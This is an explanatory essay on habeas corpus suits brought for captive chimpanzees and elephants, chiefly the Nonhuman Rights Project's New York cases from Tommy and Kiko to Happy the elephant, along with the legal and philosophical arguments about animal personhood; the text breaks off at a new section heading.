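# Habeas corpus suits for captive animals, and how anyone in another's care can contest a custodian in court

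## How habeas corpus works and who may ask for it

Habeas corpus is a court order that requires whoever holds a captive to show a lawful ground for the captivity or release the captive. Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American non-profit founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has petitioned for it on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. The petitions usually ask for transfer to a sanctuary, a larger place of captivity that does not exhibit its animals, rather than release. To order the transfer, a judge would have to accept that the animal has its own right to liberty, which American courts have refused to do. In *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court rejected a petition for an elephant named Happy. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that no court in any state had applied habeas corpus to an animal. Judges in Argentina and Ecuador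 have recognised some animals as holders of rights. In Argentina they did so partly through the amparo, a constitutional action for rights that habeas corpus does not cover.

### The steps of a case

Lawyers call the order a writ, and judges are supposed to deal with requests for one quickly. Happy's case shows the steps in order, but it moved slowly.

A habeas corpus case starts with a petition that names the captive and the custodian (whoever has physical control of the captive) and explains why the detention is unlawful. The petitioner has the burden of making a prima facie showing, which means presenting facts that would entitle the captive to relief if nobody contradicted them. Proving confinement is not enough because, as DiFiore put it, the petitioner must show that the confinement is illegal. In October 2018, the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a petition in Orleans County, New York,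 for Happy, an elephant who lived at the Bronx Zoo, at the other end of the state. It did not dispute that the zoo complied with every statute and regulation on the care of elephants, so its argument that her confinement was illegal rested entirely on a right to bodily liberty that no court had yet given an elephant.

A judge who finds the showing good enough can issue the writ, which in its old form commands the custodian to produce the captive in court. The judge can instead issue an order to show cause, which requires the custodian to appear and answer but does not decide who is right. This order is the practical choice for an elephant. The Orleans County court issued one for the elephant Happy in November 2018, according to the chronology in lawyer Jane Fisher-Byrialsen's *Brief of Amici Curiae Habeas Corpus Experts for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2021), submitted to the Court of Appeals.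 The brief supported Happy's side, and the Nonhuman Rights Project contributed to its printing cost, which is more reason for caution about the history it draws on than about its dates.

Part of the burden then shifts to the custodian, who must answer the petition. New York's statute on the procedure, article 70 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, requires the custodian to state under oath the authority and reason for the detention. In the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, three senior people at the zoo swore affidavits. They said that she was healthy, that the zoo met the standards for elephant care, that she had a history of getting on badly with other elephants, and that a move would put her long-term health at risk. A custodian can also move to dismiss the case, arguing that the law offers the petitioner no relief even if everything in the petition is true. The zoo made that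 motion in December 2018, and Happy's case was dismissed on that basis.

If the petition survives, the judge hears evidence and considers the merits, that is, whether the confinement is justified. Who carries the burden of proof at this stage is not entirely clear. Fisher-Byrialsen describes the writ as requiring captors to justify the imprisonment, while DiFiore leaves the petitioner to prove it illegal. The two accounts are consistent if the custodian must give a ground for the confinement and the petitioner must then show that the ground is inadequate. This works well enough for a convict, because the prison produces the sentence and the two sides then argue over whether it was lawful. A zoo shows that it owns the animal and is accredited, and the petitioner must then name the law the zoo is breaking. Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented in Happy's case, thought this requirement was wrong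 because judges had historically used the writ against detentions that were unjust but broke no statute.

No New York judge weighed the evidence about Happy. The Orleans County court held a hearing but then sent the case to the Bronx, where Justice Alison Tuitt dismissed it in February 2020. As Wilson pointed out, the trial court made no finding on how bad Happy's conditions were or whether a sanctuary would be better.

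New York judges will generally sustain a writ of habeas corpus only if the captive would then be entitled to immediate release. DiFiore also held this against Happy, because a sanctuary is another form of confinement. Fisher-Byrialsen's answer drew on the historian Paul Halliday, who found that the English court of King's Bench used the writ to move women and children from abusive households to safer ones. This history is a fair reply to anyone who thinks transfers are foreign to habeas corpus, but a weaker one to a New York rule supported by its own line of cases.

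The loser can appeal but must persuade a higher court that the judge got the law wrong. In New York, the first appeal goes to the Appellate Division. A second appeal, to the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, usually needs that court's permission. The Appellate Division ruled unanimously against the lawyers for Happy the elephant in 2020. The Court of Appeals agreed to hear their case in 2021 and ruled against them in 2022. It had refused to hear appeals in the earlier chimpanzee cases.

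### Whose custody, and who may ask

Most people know habeas corpus as a prisoner's remedy against the state. Zoos and private owners are a different matter, and the animal suits depend on an older use of the writ. DiFiore and Wilson agreed on this much, that judges may issue it against private custodians as well as public ones. In eighteenth-century England some husbands locked up their wives at home or in private madhouses, and the wives' supporters went to King's Bench for a writ against the husband. The historian Elizabeth Foyster, on whom Fisher-Byrialsen relies, read every surviving affidavit from the court's habeas cases over wives and children between 1738 and 1800. (She also found husbands using the writ against people who had taken in their runaway wives.)

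Courts may not accept a habeas petition against a private custodian everywhere. In *CA Shannon Minter and Evan Wolfson Amicus Letter*, the lawyers Minter and Wolfson (2023) recounted that a California court at first refused a petition for three elephants at the Fresno zoo because they were in private detention rather than state custody.

Some captives cannot petition a court themselves, such as an elephant or a prisoner whose jailer withholds pen and paper. The English Parliament's Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 let anyone complain on a detained person's behalf, and Congress wrote the same permission into the federal statute in 1948. Someone who sues on behalf of another who cannot sue for themselves is called a next friend. The next friend does not become a party to the case, which remains the captive's.

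In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), which did not involve animals, the US Supreme Court considered how close a next friend must be to the captive. Ronald Simmons had declined to appeal his death sentences for sixteen murders, and Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row, tried to appeal for him. Chief Justice Rehnquist took two conditions from earlier decisions. The next friend must explain why the captive cannot appear in person, such as mental incapacity or lack of access to a court, and must be truly dedicated to the captive's best interests. Some judges had suggested that the two must also have a significant relationship. The next friend has the burden of establishing all this.

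Whitmore did not meet the first condition, because the Arkansas courts had found Simmons competent to make his own choice. A Catholic priest had tried before him, and the Arkansas court turned him away because he had not shown that he had ever met Simmons. The rule exists to keep out "uninvited meddlers", a phrase Rehnquist took from a 1921 decision. Without it, anyone with a general grievance about the government's conduct could sue on a prisoner's behalf. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the rule too risky, because a court that applies it strictly may allow an unconstitutional execution without ever considering whether it is constitutional.

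An animal easily meets the first condition, but the second is very awkward to apply. Nobody can ask an elephant what she wants, so judging someone's dedication to her interests depends on an expert's view of those interests, and the organisations that sue may know the species much better than the individual animal. DiFiore remarked that the elephant experts who swore affidavits for Happy had not commented on Happy's own circumstances.

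### Legal persons and the two kinds of writ

Under the definition Fisher-Byrialsen uses, a legal person is any entity that can have a legal right. Companies, trusts and even ships can sue, and infants and people in a vegetative state can sue through others. Whether Happy is a person is therefore a legal question rather than a biological one. But the argument risks being circular. Her lawyers ask for a right and the judge replies that only persons have rights, yet a person is defined as any entity that can have them.

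In 2014 the Third Department, one of the four branches of New York's Appellate Division, tied rights to duties when it held that a chimpanzee could not be a person because it could not bear legal duties. The obvious objection is that infants have rights but no duties. DiFiore answered that humans as a species have the capacity to take on duties, while other animals have it "neither individually nor collectively". Companies fit this reasoning because they bear duties, but they have no use for habeas corpus because they cannot be physically confined.

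The point about duties concerns what an individual can do, so it does not easily support a rule about species. DiFiore stated outright the further premise this rule needs, which is that the writ protects humans because they are humans. Wilson wanted to drop the word "person" from the argument altogether. An elephant is neither a human being nor an inanimate object, and he thought the court should have asked which rights the law ought to give her based on what she is like.

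How a judge decides who may seek habeas corpus depends on whether the writ is statutory or common-law. A legislature sets out a statutory writ in an act, so the judge must work out whom the legislators meant by words such as "person". Legislators writing about prisoners did not have elephants in mind, which largely rules out a statutory writ for elephants. Judges developed the common-law writ through their decisions, and they can develop it further.

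New York's courts disagreed for some years about whether Article 70, the state's habeas corpus statute, or the common law determines who may use the writ. In 2014 the Third Department held that the legislature had not meant to change when the writ was available, so judges must look to the common law. In 2017 the First Department, which covers the Bronx, held that the word "person" in Article 70 limited the writ to human beings. Both courts ruled against the chimpanzee. In 2022 the Court of Appeals treated the statute as purely procedural, and Chief Judge DiFiore accepted that the courts, not the legislature, ultimately define the scope of the common-law writ.

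Because of this difference, a judge interpreting a statute can say that any extension is for the legislature, while a judge applying the common law has the power to extend it herself and must give a reason for not doing so. DiFiore's reasons included the disruption of farming, medical research and pet ownership, and the lack of any clear standard for deciding which species qualify. She still ended by directing the debate to the legislature. A court can consistently hold a power and think it unwise to use, but that is a policy judgment, and another common-law court is free to decide otherwise.

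### Animals as plaintiffs in federal court

Before 2013, lawyers had tried the more direct approach of suing in federal court with the animals themselves as plaintiffs. The obstacle to such suits is standing, the right to bring a particular claim in court. Judge William Fletcher (2004) divided standing into two questions in *Cetacean Community v. Bush*. In that case, a self-appointed lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins to stop the US Navy from using a low-frequency sonar in wartime until the government had reviewed its effects, which he said included tissue damage and disrupted feeding and mating.

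The first question comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real cases and controversies. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a judgment would probably redress. Fletcher saw no reason why this should bar animals from suing. He reasoned that if Congress can authorise suits in the name of companies, ships and infants, it can authorise one in the name of a whale. The second question is whether Congress has done so, and Fletcher ruled against the whales on it. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue, and Congress defined "person" with a list of individuals, companies and public bodies. Fletcher wrote that animals are "the protected rather than the protectors". He found that the three other statutes the lawyer had cited didn't authorise animals to sue either.

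Fletcher also had to deal with a 1988 opinion in which his own court had described an endangered Hawaiian bird as winging its way into federal court as a plaintiff. He treated this as a rhetorical flourish. Humans were also plaintiffs in that case, and nobody had contested their standing, so the court had never needed to decide whether the bird had standing.

In October 2011, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and five individuals sued as next friends of five orcas at SeaWorld. They relied on the Thirteenth Amendment rather than a statute, and claimed that the orcas' captivity was slavery. The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case, *Tilikum v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc* (2012), within four months. Judge Jeffrey Miller consulted an 1864 dictionary that defined slavery as the subjection of one person to another. He added that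 the amendment makes an exception for the punishment of crime, and that only people commit crimes.

PETA's side replied that judges had enlarged constitutional rights before, in cases on school segregation and sex discrimination. Miller thought those cases were different because they interpreted open phrases such as "due process" and "equal protection", whose meaning shifts with social norms, while the Thirteenth Amendment addresses a single issue. Since the amendment gave orcas no right, no judgment under it could redress their injury, so they had no standing. The court thus treated the question of who can hold a right as a question of who may sue, and it did not consider the conditions in which the orcas were kept.

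The last and best known of the three, *Naruto v. Slater*, concerned a macaque called Naruto who allegedly took photographs of himself in 2011 with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended in an Indonesian reserve. PETA later sued Slater for infringing the monkey's copyright. Judge Carlos Bea (2018) held that Fletcher's ruling obliged him to accept that Naruto had standing under Article III. The claim still failed because the Copyright Act nowhere authorises animals to sue, and its provisions on widows and children make sense only for humans.

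Bea also ruled that PETA could not sue as Naruto's next friend. PETA claimed no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal, and in any case Bea would not recognise next friends for animals until Congress expressly allowed them. Judge N. Randy Smith agreed with the outcome but thought the court should have stopped once it found that PETA was not a next friend. He objected that the majority's reasoning lets a stranger who fails as a next friend continue somebody else's suit.

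PETA had meanwhile settled with Slater, who promised a quarter of his future gross revenue from the picture to charities that protect the monkeys and their habitat, according to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*. Both judges criticised PETA for making the deal after the oral argument had suggested it would lose. Bea understandably quoted an old warning that next friends risk turning the real party into "a pawn to be manipulated on a chessboard larger than his own case".

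### Wise's turn to the state courts

Wise's organisation, then called the Center for the Expansion of Fundamental Rights, applied to take part in the orca case as a friend of the court. Miller accepted a written memorandum but refused to hear oral argument from it. *Naruto* came too late to influence Wise, but the two earlier rulings were already discouraging. Under them, a lawyer for animals in federal court would have to persuade Congress to name animals as plaintiffs, or find a clause of the Constitution that already covered them. State common law required neither. Wise also knew the common law's history, having published a book in 2005 on the English habeas case that freed James Somerset, an enslaved man.

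He chose species that suited the argument he meant to make. Judges extend the common law by analogy from earlier cases, and all the earlier habeas cases concern humans, so the lawyers wanted animals whose minds experts could describe on oath in terms a judge would recognise. For Happy, they filed affidavits stating that elephants direct their own behaviour instead of merely responding by reflex, and have self-awareness, long-term memory and empathy. Fisher-Byrialsen acknowledged that this was a matter of advocacy. She wrote in a footnote that likeness to humans is a simple way to put the issue to a common-law court, but is not what entitles an animal to rights.

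A drawback of this tactic is that it raises the question of which animals qualify, and DiFiore asked about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens. A test based on the capacity to suffer would be easier to defend philosophically, but it would cover far more animals, which is presumably why nobody led with it in court.

New York offered the Nonhuman Rights Project several advantages as a place to file. Its judges issue the writ against private custodians, and its legislature cannot curtail the writ. Article 70 of the state's civil practice rules lets someone petition on a captive's behalf, and it allows an appeal even if a judge refuses to issue an order to show cause. A defeat in one state also does not bind the courts of others, and the organisation later filed for elephants in Connecticut and California.

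The Nonhuman Rights Project also seems to have chosen its courts strategically within New York. By 2017 it had taken chimpanzee cases to all four departments of the Appellate Division and lost in each. When it filed for the elephant Happy the next year, it chose Orleans County, which belongs to the Fourth Department. This avoided the First Department, which had just held that the writ was for humans only. The zoo's lawyers asked the court to move the case to the Bronx, and the court did so in January 2019.

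## The New York chimpanzee cases, 2013 to 2018

In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project filed three nearly identical habeas petitions in three New York counties on behalf of four chimpanzees. Justice Barbara Jaffe, a Manhattan trial judge who later heard one of the cases, wrote in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015) that the group went to court after learning that three of the seven chimpanzees it knew of in the state had recently died.

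### Four chimpanzees and three refusals

Patrick Lavery kept a chimpanzee named Tommy in a cage in a shed on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, in Fulton County. He had taken Tommy over in 2008, when the previous owner died. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, Tommy's only company was a television. Lavery told a local newspaper that Tommy liked being by himself.

Carmen and Christie Presti kept Kiko caged in a storefront next to their house in Niagara Falls, where they ran a non-profit called The Primate Sanctuary. He was at least partly deaf. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Kiko*, a profile on its website, quotes the Prestis' explanation that a trainer on a Tarzan film hit him on the head after he bit an actor. Carmen Presti told Newsday in 2015 that he had never chained Kiko. He said the chimpanzee lived alone because his brother had died and his "spells" upset the other animals.

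Hercules and Leo were research subjects at Stony Brook University, a state university on Long Island, where scientists studied how chimpanzees move. They were three years old when they arrived in 2010, according to the *Case Summary* (2023) by A-LAW, a British animal-law group. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of cases about the rights of nature, records that the university leased them from the New Iberia Research Center in Louisiana.

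The petitions asked for transfer to a sanctuary in Florida. They did not accuse any of the custodians of breaking a law or ask for better conditions. The lawyers told one court that the owner complied with the statutes but that the statutes were inappropriate. Their evidence was affidavits from psychologists, anthropologists and primatologists on what chimpanzees in general can do, such as recognise themselves in mirrors, plan, use signs and grieve. This approach kept the question of liberty separate from the question of welfare, but it left a judge who felt sorry for Tommy with no smaller remedy to offer.

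All three trial judges refused to sign even an order to show cause. The judges in Fulton and Niagara counties heard the petitioners' lawyers without the owners present and ruled that a chimpanzee is not a person under habeas corpus law. The Suffolk County judge reached the same conclusion without a hearing, in a few lines written on the proposed order.

On appeal, the Second Department dismissed Hercules and Leo's case in 2014, holding that nobody has an automatic right to appeal a ruling that a judge made without notice to the other side. The Third Department read the habeas statute differently and heard Tommy's appeal as of right. It was the only one of the three courts to address whether a chimpanzee is a legal person. The Fourth Department heard Kiko's appeal. In *Matter of the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Presti* (2015), five of its judges assumed for the sake of argument that Kiko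 was a person but ruled against him because his lawyers wanted a transfer, not a release.

### Rights in exchange for duties

Presiding Justice Karen Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, wrote for a unanimous panel of five. She accepted that the lack of any precedent for an animal did not settle the matter, since judges had extended the writ before. Her reasons for not extending it to Tommy make up an argument in five steps:

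1. Society gives its members rights in exchange for their agreement, express or implied, to accept responsibilities. This is a version of social contract theory, the idea that political society rests on an agreement among its members. Peters took it from two articles by Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University.
2. The law therefore defines a person as a bearer of both rights and duties. For this she cited *Black's Law Dictionary*, two old treatises and decisions from several other states.
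3. Companies and towns count as persons because they too bear duties in return for their rights.
4. Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, submit to social responsibilities or answer in law for what they do.
5. It is therefore inappropriate to give them legal rights such as the right to liberty.

Peters added that animals still had legal protection without rights, because New York punishes cruelty and, with exceptions, forbids people to keep primates as pets. She said the lawyers could ask the legislature for more protection.

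The argument relies heavily on a shaky claim about definitions. If a person is anything that can have rights *or* duties, as the Nonhuman Rights Project defines the word, Tommy's inability to bear duties does not show that he isn't a person. Peters used a dictionary entry in which an artificial person has "the rights and duties" of a human being. The later edition that Jaffe quoted has "most of the rights and duties", which leaves room for an entity that lacks some of them. In any case, a dictionary records how lawyers have used a word, and Tommy's lawyers were openly asking the court to use it in a new way.

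The idea that rights are given in exchange for duties doesn't fit the history of habeas corpus well. The Nonhuman Rights Project pointed out that judges had granted the writ to slaves, and that the US Supreme Court had opened it to foreign detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Neither group had made a bargain with the society that held them. The lawyers also thought Peters had mistaken the kind of right at stake. A creditor has what legal theorists call a claim-right, which means that somebody else has a duty to pay. The lawyers argued that bodily liberty is an immunity-right, which protects its holder from what others might do, and that the holder doesn't have to be capable of duties. They probably didn't need the distinction, since a baby isn't capable of duties either and can still hold a claim-right, for example by inheriting a debt owed to an estate.

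The main difficulty for the argument is that a newborn fails step 4 as completely as a chimpanzee does, and so does an adult with advanced dementia or a very severe cognitive disability. These are realistic examples in a habeas case. Jaffe's list of the writ's uses in New York outside criminal law included child custody disputes, psychiatric patients' challenges to their detention, and cases involving an elderly woman whose captors had hidden her from her family and friends and a wife who wanted her incapacitated husband back from his daughter. A test that required each captive to show a capacity for duties would exclude many of the people for whom judges have used the writ against private custodians.

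Peters anticipated the objection that some humans cannot bear duties either, and answered it in a footnote. Some humans are less able to bear duties than others, she wrote, but "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility", so nothing in her decision should limit the rights of any human. But a newborn cannot bear duties at all. The footnote also conflicts with the first step of her argument, which treats rights as part of an exchange, because each party to an exchange must give something. An infant who will never be able to accept a responsibility gets its rights because other humans can. There may be good reasons for granting those rights, but the infant gives nothing in return. Steven Wise, whose organisation had lost the case, attacked the ruling in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* and called its ground unprecedented.

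### Justice Jaffe's order

The Second Department had disposed of the case of Hercules and Leo without discussing the chimpanzees, so the Nonhuman Rights Project filed it again in Manhattan. On 20 April 2015 Jaffe signed an order that required Stony Brook to come to court and justify the detention. The Nonhuman Rights Project's lawyers had drafted the order, as petitioners usually do. Their *Proposed Order to Show Cause and Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2015) caused trouble because its heading included the words "Writ of Habeas Corpus".

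The organisation argued in a press release the same day that New York judges can issue such an order only for a legal person, so by issuing one for Hercules and Leo, Jaffe had "implicitly" found them to be persons. Common Dreams (2015), an American news site, was among the outlets that reported the order as a recognition of personhood. The next day Jaffe struck the words "writ of habeas corpus" from the order. The hearing went ahead in May.

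Even without the amendment, the press release had poor grounds for inferring from Jaffe's signature that the chimpanzees were persons. An order to show cause leaves every question open, including whether the writ protects that kind of captive. Jaffe later wrote that she had signed the order, "without granting a writ of habeas corpus", because the earlier judges had ruled without hearing both sides. The organisation's own lawyers had told her on the first page of their petition that she did not have to decide whether the chimpanzees were persons before she signed.

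Jaffe ruled against the chimpanzees on 29 July 2015, but she agreed with their lawyers on most of the preliminary issues. The state's attorney general, who defended the university, argued that the Nonhuman Rights Project needed a substantial relationship with Hercules and Leo before it could sue for them. Jaffe found no such condition in New York's statute, which is much less demanding than the federal test for a next friend. The attorney general also argued that the Suffolk County judge had already decided the case. Jaffe replied that he had refused, without a hearing, to sign the group's papers, and that a failed habeas petition does not traditionally prevent another. In New York, a judge who refuses to issue a valid writ must pay the captive $1,000.

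Jaffe was cautious about personhood. She described it as a policy question of "who counts under our law" and noted that the answer had changed a great deal since the time when only white men with property had full rights. But she refused to treat the past mistreatment of slaves and women as a legal analogy for animals. She firmly rejected the argument that relief should be denied because a ruling for chimpanzees would flood the courts with claims for pets and farm animals.

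The judge's place in the court hierarchy decided the case. A trial judge in Manhattan answers to the First Department. Where that court has not ruled on a point, she must follow any other department that has, whether or not she finds the reasoning persuasive. In July 2015 the only appellate ruling on whether chimpanzees are persons was the one against Tommy, so it bound her. The Fourth Department's ruling against Kiko did not bind her, because earlier First Department authority allowed the writ for a transfer between institutions. Hercules and Leo therefore lost on the duties argument alone, though the judge wrote that efforts to extend rights to chimpanzees might some day succeed.

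Wise celebrated the decision in *That's One Small Step for a Judge*, and in the rest of the title he called it a giant leap for his organisation. That is a lot to claim for a dismissal, but he did make one solid gain, because this was the only chimpanzee case in which a custodian had to come to court and give reasons.

### The second Lavery ruling

The Court of Appeals refused to hear Tommy's and Kiko's appeals in September 2015. The Nonhuman Rights Project then filed new petitions for both in Manhattan, in December 2015 and January 2016. Its lawyers still argued that the Third Department was wrong to test whether chimpanzees as a species could bear duties, but on appeal they also argued that Kiko himself could bear duties and responsibilities. New affidavits, including one from the primatologist Jane Goodall, described chimpanzees who follow rules, punish those who break social norms, look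 after orphans and protect weaker members of the group on dangerous crossings.

Jaffe declined to sign either order, and the First Department upheld her decision in June 2017. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Justice Troy Webber (2017) gave several grounds, each sufficient on its own. The petitions repeated earlier ones without new circumstances, and the statute allows a court to reject such petitions. The word "person" in the statute did not cover animals. The lawyers sought a transfer rather than release. The subject was also better suited to the legislature than to the courts.

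The new evidence on duties failed because Webber held that social responsibilities, such as guarding a crossing, do not make a chimpanzee legally accountable. She observed that nobody claimed a chimpanzee could be fit to stand trial. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor who wrote in support of the chimpanzees, had mentioned the medieval courts that tried animals for attacking people and eating crops. She answered that none of those trials was modern or took place in New York. She was surely right that these were poor precedents, but fitness for trial is a bad test of who may have habeas corpus. It requires a defendant to understand the proceedings and help with the defence. People who can do neither still have the writ, and some need it more than most because they are in locked hospitals.

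The lawyers raised infants and comatose people again. Webber replied only that the argument "ignores the fact that these are still human beings, members of the human community". Peters had at least given a reason why species mattered, that humans in general can bear duties, whereas Webber treated species membership itself as the reason. She likewise considered companies persons because humans own them, and she dismissed the legal personhood of a New Zealand river as irrelevant to New York.

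### The philosophers' answer

In February 2018, when the Nonhuman Rights Project asked the Court of Appeals to hear the two cases, seventeen philosophers offered a brief supporting the project. In *Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant*, Andrews, Comstock and colleagues (2018) argued that the lower courts had switched between incompatible ideas of a person. They also argued that any idea of a person that includes every human and excludes every other animal depends on arbitrary choices.

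The philosophers first addressed the argument that infants have rights because they are human. If being human matters in itself, a judge who accepts this argument has picked one level of biological classification without saying why it matters morally. If being human matters because humans typically have certain capacities, the judge should ask whether the individual before the court has them. The philosophers also denied that biology provides a human essence. Species shade into one another over time, and any trait proposed as the mark of humanity excludes some humans or includes some other animals. Humans and chimpanzees belong to the same biological family and are about as closely related as African and Indian elephants, so a judge who draws the line at the species needs to explain why it shouldn't be drawn at the family.

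Andrews and colleagues' treatment of the social contract was more damaging to the Third Department's reasoning, because it used that court's own authorities. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all thought that people had rights before any contract and gave some of them up when they made it. Only persons can make a contract, so the contract cannot create persons. It turns them into citizens, who then owe obedience to the law. An infant or a severely disabled adult can be a person without ever becoming a party to the contract, and in principle so can Tommy. The *Philosophers Amicus Letter* (2023), written for a later case, repeats the point and adds that contract theory would be implausible if it left such people out. Andrews and colleagues needed to show only that chimpanzees' inability to enter a contract is no evidence against their being persons, and the argument does this, though it does not show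 that chimpanzees are persons.

They then took Webber's phrase about the human community literally. If membership comes from relationships of dependence and care, people made Tommy and Kiko members by taking them from other chimpanzees and making them rely on humans for food and shelter. But people have also made dogs and pigs dependent on humans. The philosophers would extend membership to any sentient individual who lives in such relationships and would suffer from exclusion, which would not reassure a court worried about farming.

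The last idea of a person, which the Nonhuman Rights Project itself relied on, is based on capacities, above all autonomy. Andrews and colleagues used a modest definition from the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp and the psychologist Victoria Wobber, under which an act is autonomous if the individual starts it intentionally, with adequate information and free of controlling influences. Chimpanzees who plan their foraging and wait for a larger reward seem to act autonomously by this definition. The philosophers presented autonomy as sufficient but not necessary for personhood, so that recognizing chimpanzees as persons would not exclude infants.

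That move protects infants, but it doesn't explain what makes them persons. The philosophers answered that a person needs several properties from a list, that any choice of which ones would be arbitrary, and that no defensible minimum separates persons from near-persons. This may well be true, but it is nearly useless to a trial judge, and it doesn't obviously cover the comatose patient the lawyers themselves had brought up. A defender of the species rule could reply that legal rules often draw a crude line instead of an accurate one, and that humans who would do badly on a test of capacities are safer if courts never test any human. Neither Peters nor Webber made that argument. It is better than the ones they made, though it only justifies counting every human as a person and gives no reason to exclude chimpanzees.

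### Judge Fahey's doubts

On 8 May 2018 the Court of Appeals accepted the philosophers' brief but refused to hear the cases. Five judges voted to refuse, two took no part, and the court as a whole gave no reasons. Judge Eugene Fahey (2018) voted with the others but wrote a separate seven-page opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. He said he would probably have ruled against the chimpanzees because the petitions repeated earlier ones. But he stressed that a refusal to hear an appeal "is not a decision on the merits", and that the court would eventually have to face the question.

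Most of the opinion attacks the lower courts' reasoning. Fahey cited New York cases in which people had sought the writ for a young child and for an elderly relative. He concluded that the writ does not depend on being able to bear duties, a conclusion the Third Department had tried to avoid in its footnote. He used the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between a moral agent, who can choose to act as morality requires, and a moral patient, whom others can wrong. An infant is a patient but not an agent, and the writ protects patients. Without the argument about duties, he wrote, the refusal rests on "nothing more than the premise" that chimpanzees belong to another species. He also thought the First Department had misread its main authority on transfers, which in his view allows courts to use the writ to move a captive to a different kind of institution.

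Fahey wanted to ask whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, rather than whether it is a person. He said the answer would depend on the intrinsic nature of chimpanzees "as a species". So he, too, would judge Tommy by his species, but based on what chimpanzees are like rather than what people call them. He was impressed by the affidavits and called them unrebutted. They were unrebutted mainly because no judge had ever made Lavery or the Prestis answer them.

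Judge Fahey ended his opinion by writing that he had struggled since 2015 with whether the court had been right to refuse the first appeals, and that he still doubted it. A chimpanzee may arguably not be a person, he wrote, but "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing". This was the first real encouragement the Nonhuman Rights Project had received from a judge of the state's highest court, but it had no legal force, and the lower courts' rulings stood. Two years later, lawyers for the elephant Happy relied on similar arguments in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, and the Appellate Division's First Department refused to overrule any part of its 2017 decision.

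### What became of the chimpanzees

Tommy had left New York by then, moved out of the state in 2015 according to state and federal records that the Nonhuman Rights Project obtained. During his first appeal, the Third Department had forbidden his owners to move him to Florida. Lavery told a newspaper in 2021 that he couldn't remember where he had sent him. The organisation traced Tommy to the DeYoung Family Zoo in Wallace, Michigan, and was preparing a new suit there when it received more records in November 2023. According to the organisation, a federal official had written that Tommy was found dead in February 2022, "curled up in his sleeping spot". The organisation later sued over the chimpanzees still at the zoo and lost in the Michigan Court of Appeals in October 2025 (Michigan Public, *Animal rights group plans Supreme Court appeal over rights of chimps*, 2025).

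Kiko probably died in 2016. The Nonhuman Rights Project inferred this from state records that do not name him, and the Prestis did not reply to its questions. It later stated the death as fact in emails to supporters, but the evidence it has published does not confirm it.

If the organisation is right about both chimpanzees, one was dead and the other was in Michigan at the time of the 2017 ruling and Fahey's opinion. The judges described them as living in cages in Niagara Falls and Gloversville because the petitions did. Habeas corpus guards against such mistakes by letting a judge make the custodian produce the captive or at least swear to where the captive is, but no judge had asked Lavery or the Prestis to do either.

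Hercules and Leo moved to Project Chimps, a sanctuary in Georgia, early in 2018, according to Newsday's *NY's highest court rejects bid to grant chimps ‘legal personhood’*. No court ordered the move, and their lawyers had proposed a different sanctuary, in Florida. Their owner, New Iberia, had agreed with Project Chimps in 2016 to retire all 220 of its remaining research chimpanzees there. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Chimpanzee News Round Up* connects retirements of this kind with the federal government's decision to list captive chimpanzees as endangered, which made invasive research on them much harder. The lawsuit may have made Stony Brook more willing to give up the pair, but they moved under the 2016 agreement, which also covered many chimpanzees for whom nobody had gone to court.

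## Happy the elephant in New York, 2018 to 2022

Tommy's and Kiko's owners never had to justify their custody to a judge. In Happy's case, the Nonhuman Rights Project challenged a better-equipped custodian, the Bronx Zoo. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo, had its own curators, veterinarians and lawyers to answer the petition. The case took almost four years and led to the first full ruling by New York's highest court on whether habeas corpus can protect an animal.

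### Happy's life in the Bronx

Captors took Happy and six other calves from the wild, probably in Thailand, in the early 1970s. A safari park in California bought her for $800 and named the seven calves after the dwarfs in *Snow White*, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *The fight to free Happy*. In 1977 she and an elephant named Grumpy arrived at the Bronx Zoo. They gave rides and performed tricks through the 1980s, and the zoo had Happy play tug-of-war against Fordham University's football team.

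In 2002 two other elephants at the zoo, Patty and Maxine, injured Grumpy so badly that the zoo euthanised her. The zoo separated Happy from the pair and gave her a younger companion, Sammie, but Sammie fell ill and the zoo euthanised her too. From 2006 Happy lived without a companion in an enclosure of about an acre. Around that time the zoo announced it would acquire no more elephants. After Maxine died in 2018, only Happy and Patty remained, on opposite sides of a barrier.

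DiFiore briefly noted that Happy had lived at the zoo for 45 years and that the zoo kept her apart from Patty because the two were hostile to each other. The petitioner complained that Happy had too little contact with other elephants but alleged no other mistreatment. DiFiore also noted that the zoo complied with the law and that the experts had not addressed Happy's own circumstances.

DiFiore did not mention that Patty was one of the elephants who had attacked Grumpy. The omission matters because the zoo's director, James Breheny, said Happy was housed separately because she had a history of getting on badly with other elephants. Wilson pointed out that she had lived with Grumpy for 25 years. He also relied on the petitioner's evidence about Happy herself, which was thin but included videos in which she did only five things, among them grazing, dusting herself and standing with one or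 two feet off the ground, possibly to rest painful feet.

On a motion to dismiss, judges draw every reasonable inference in the petitioner's favour, which should have helped Happy. Wilson explicitly applied that rule. DiFiore set out both sides' affidavits, though her legal reasons would have defeated the petition even if everything in it were true.

### A sympathetic trial judge

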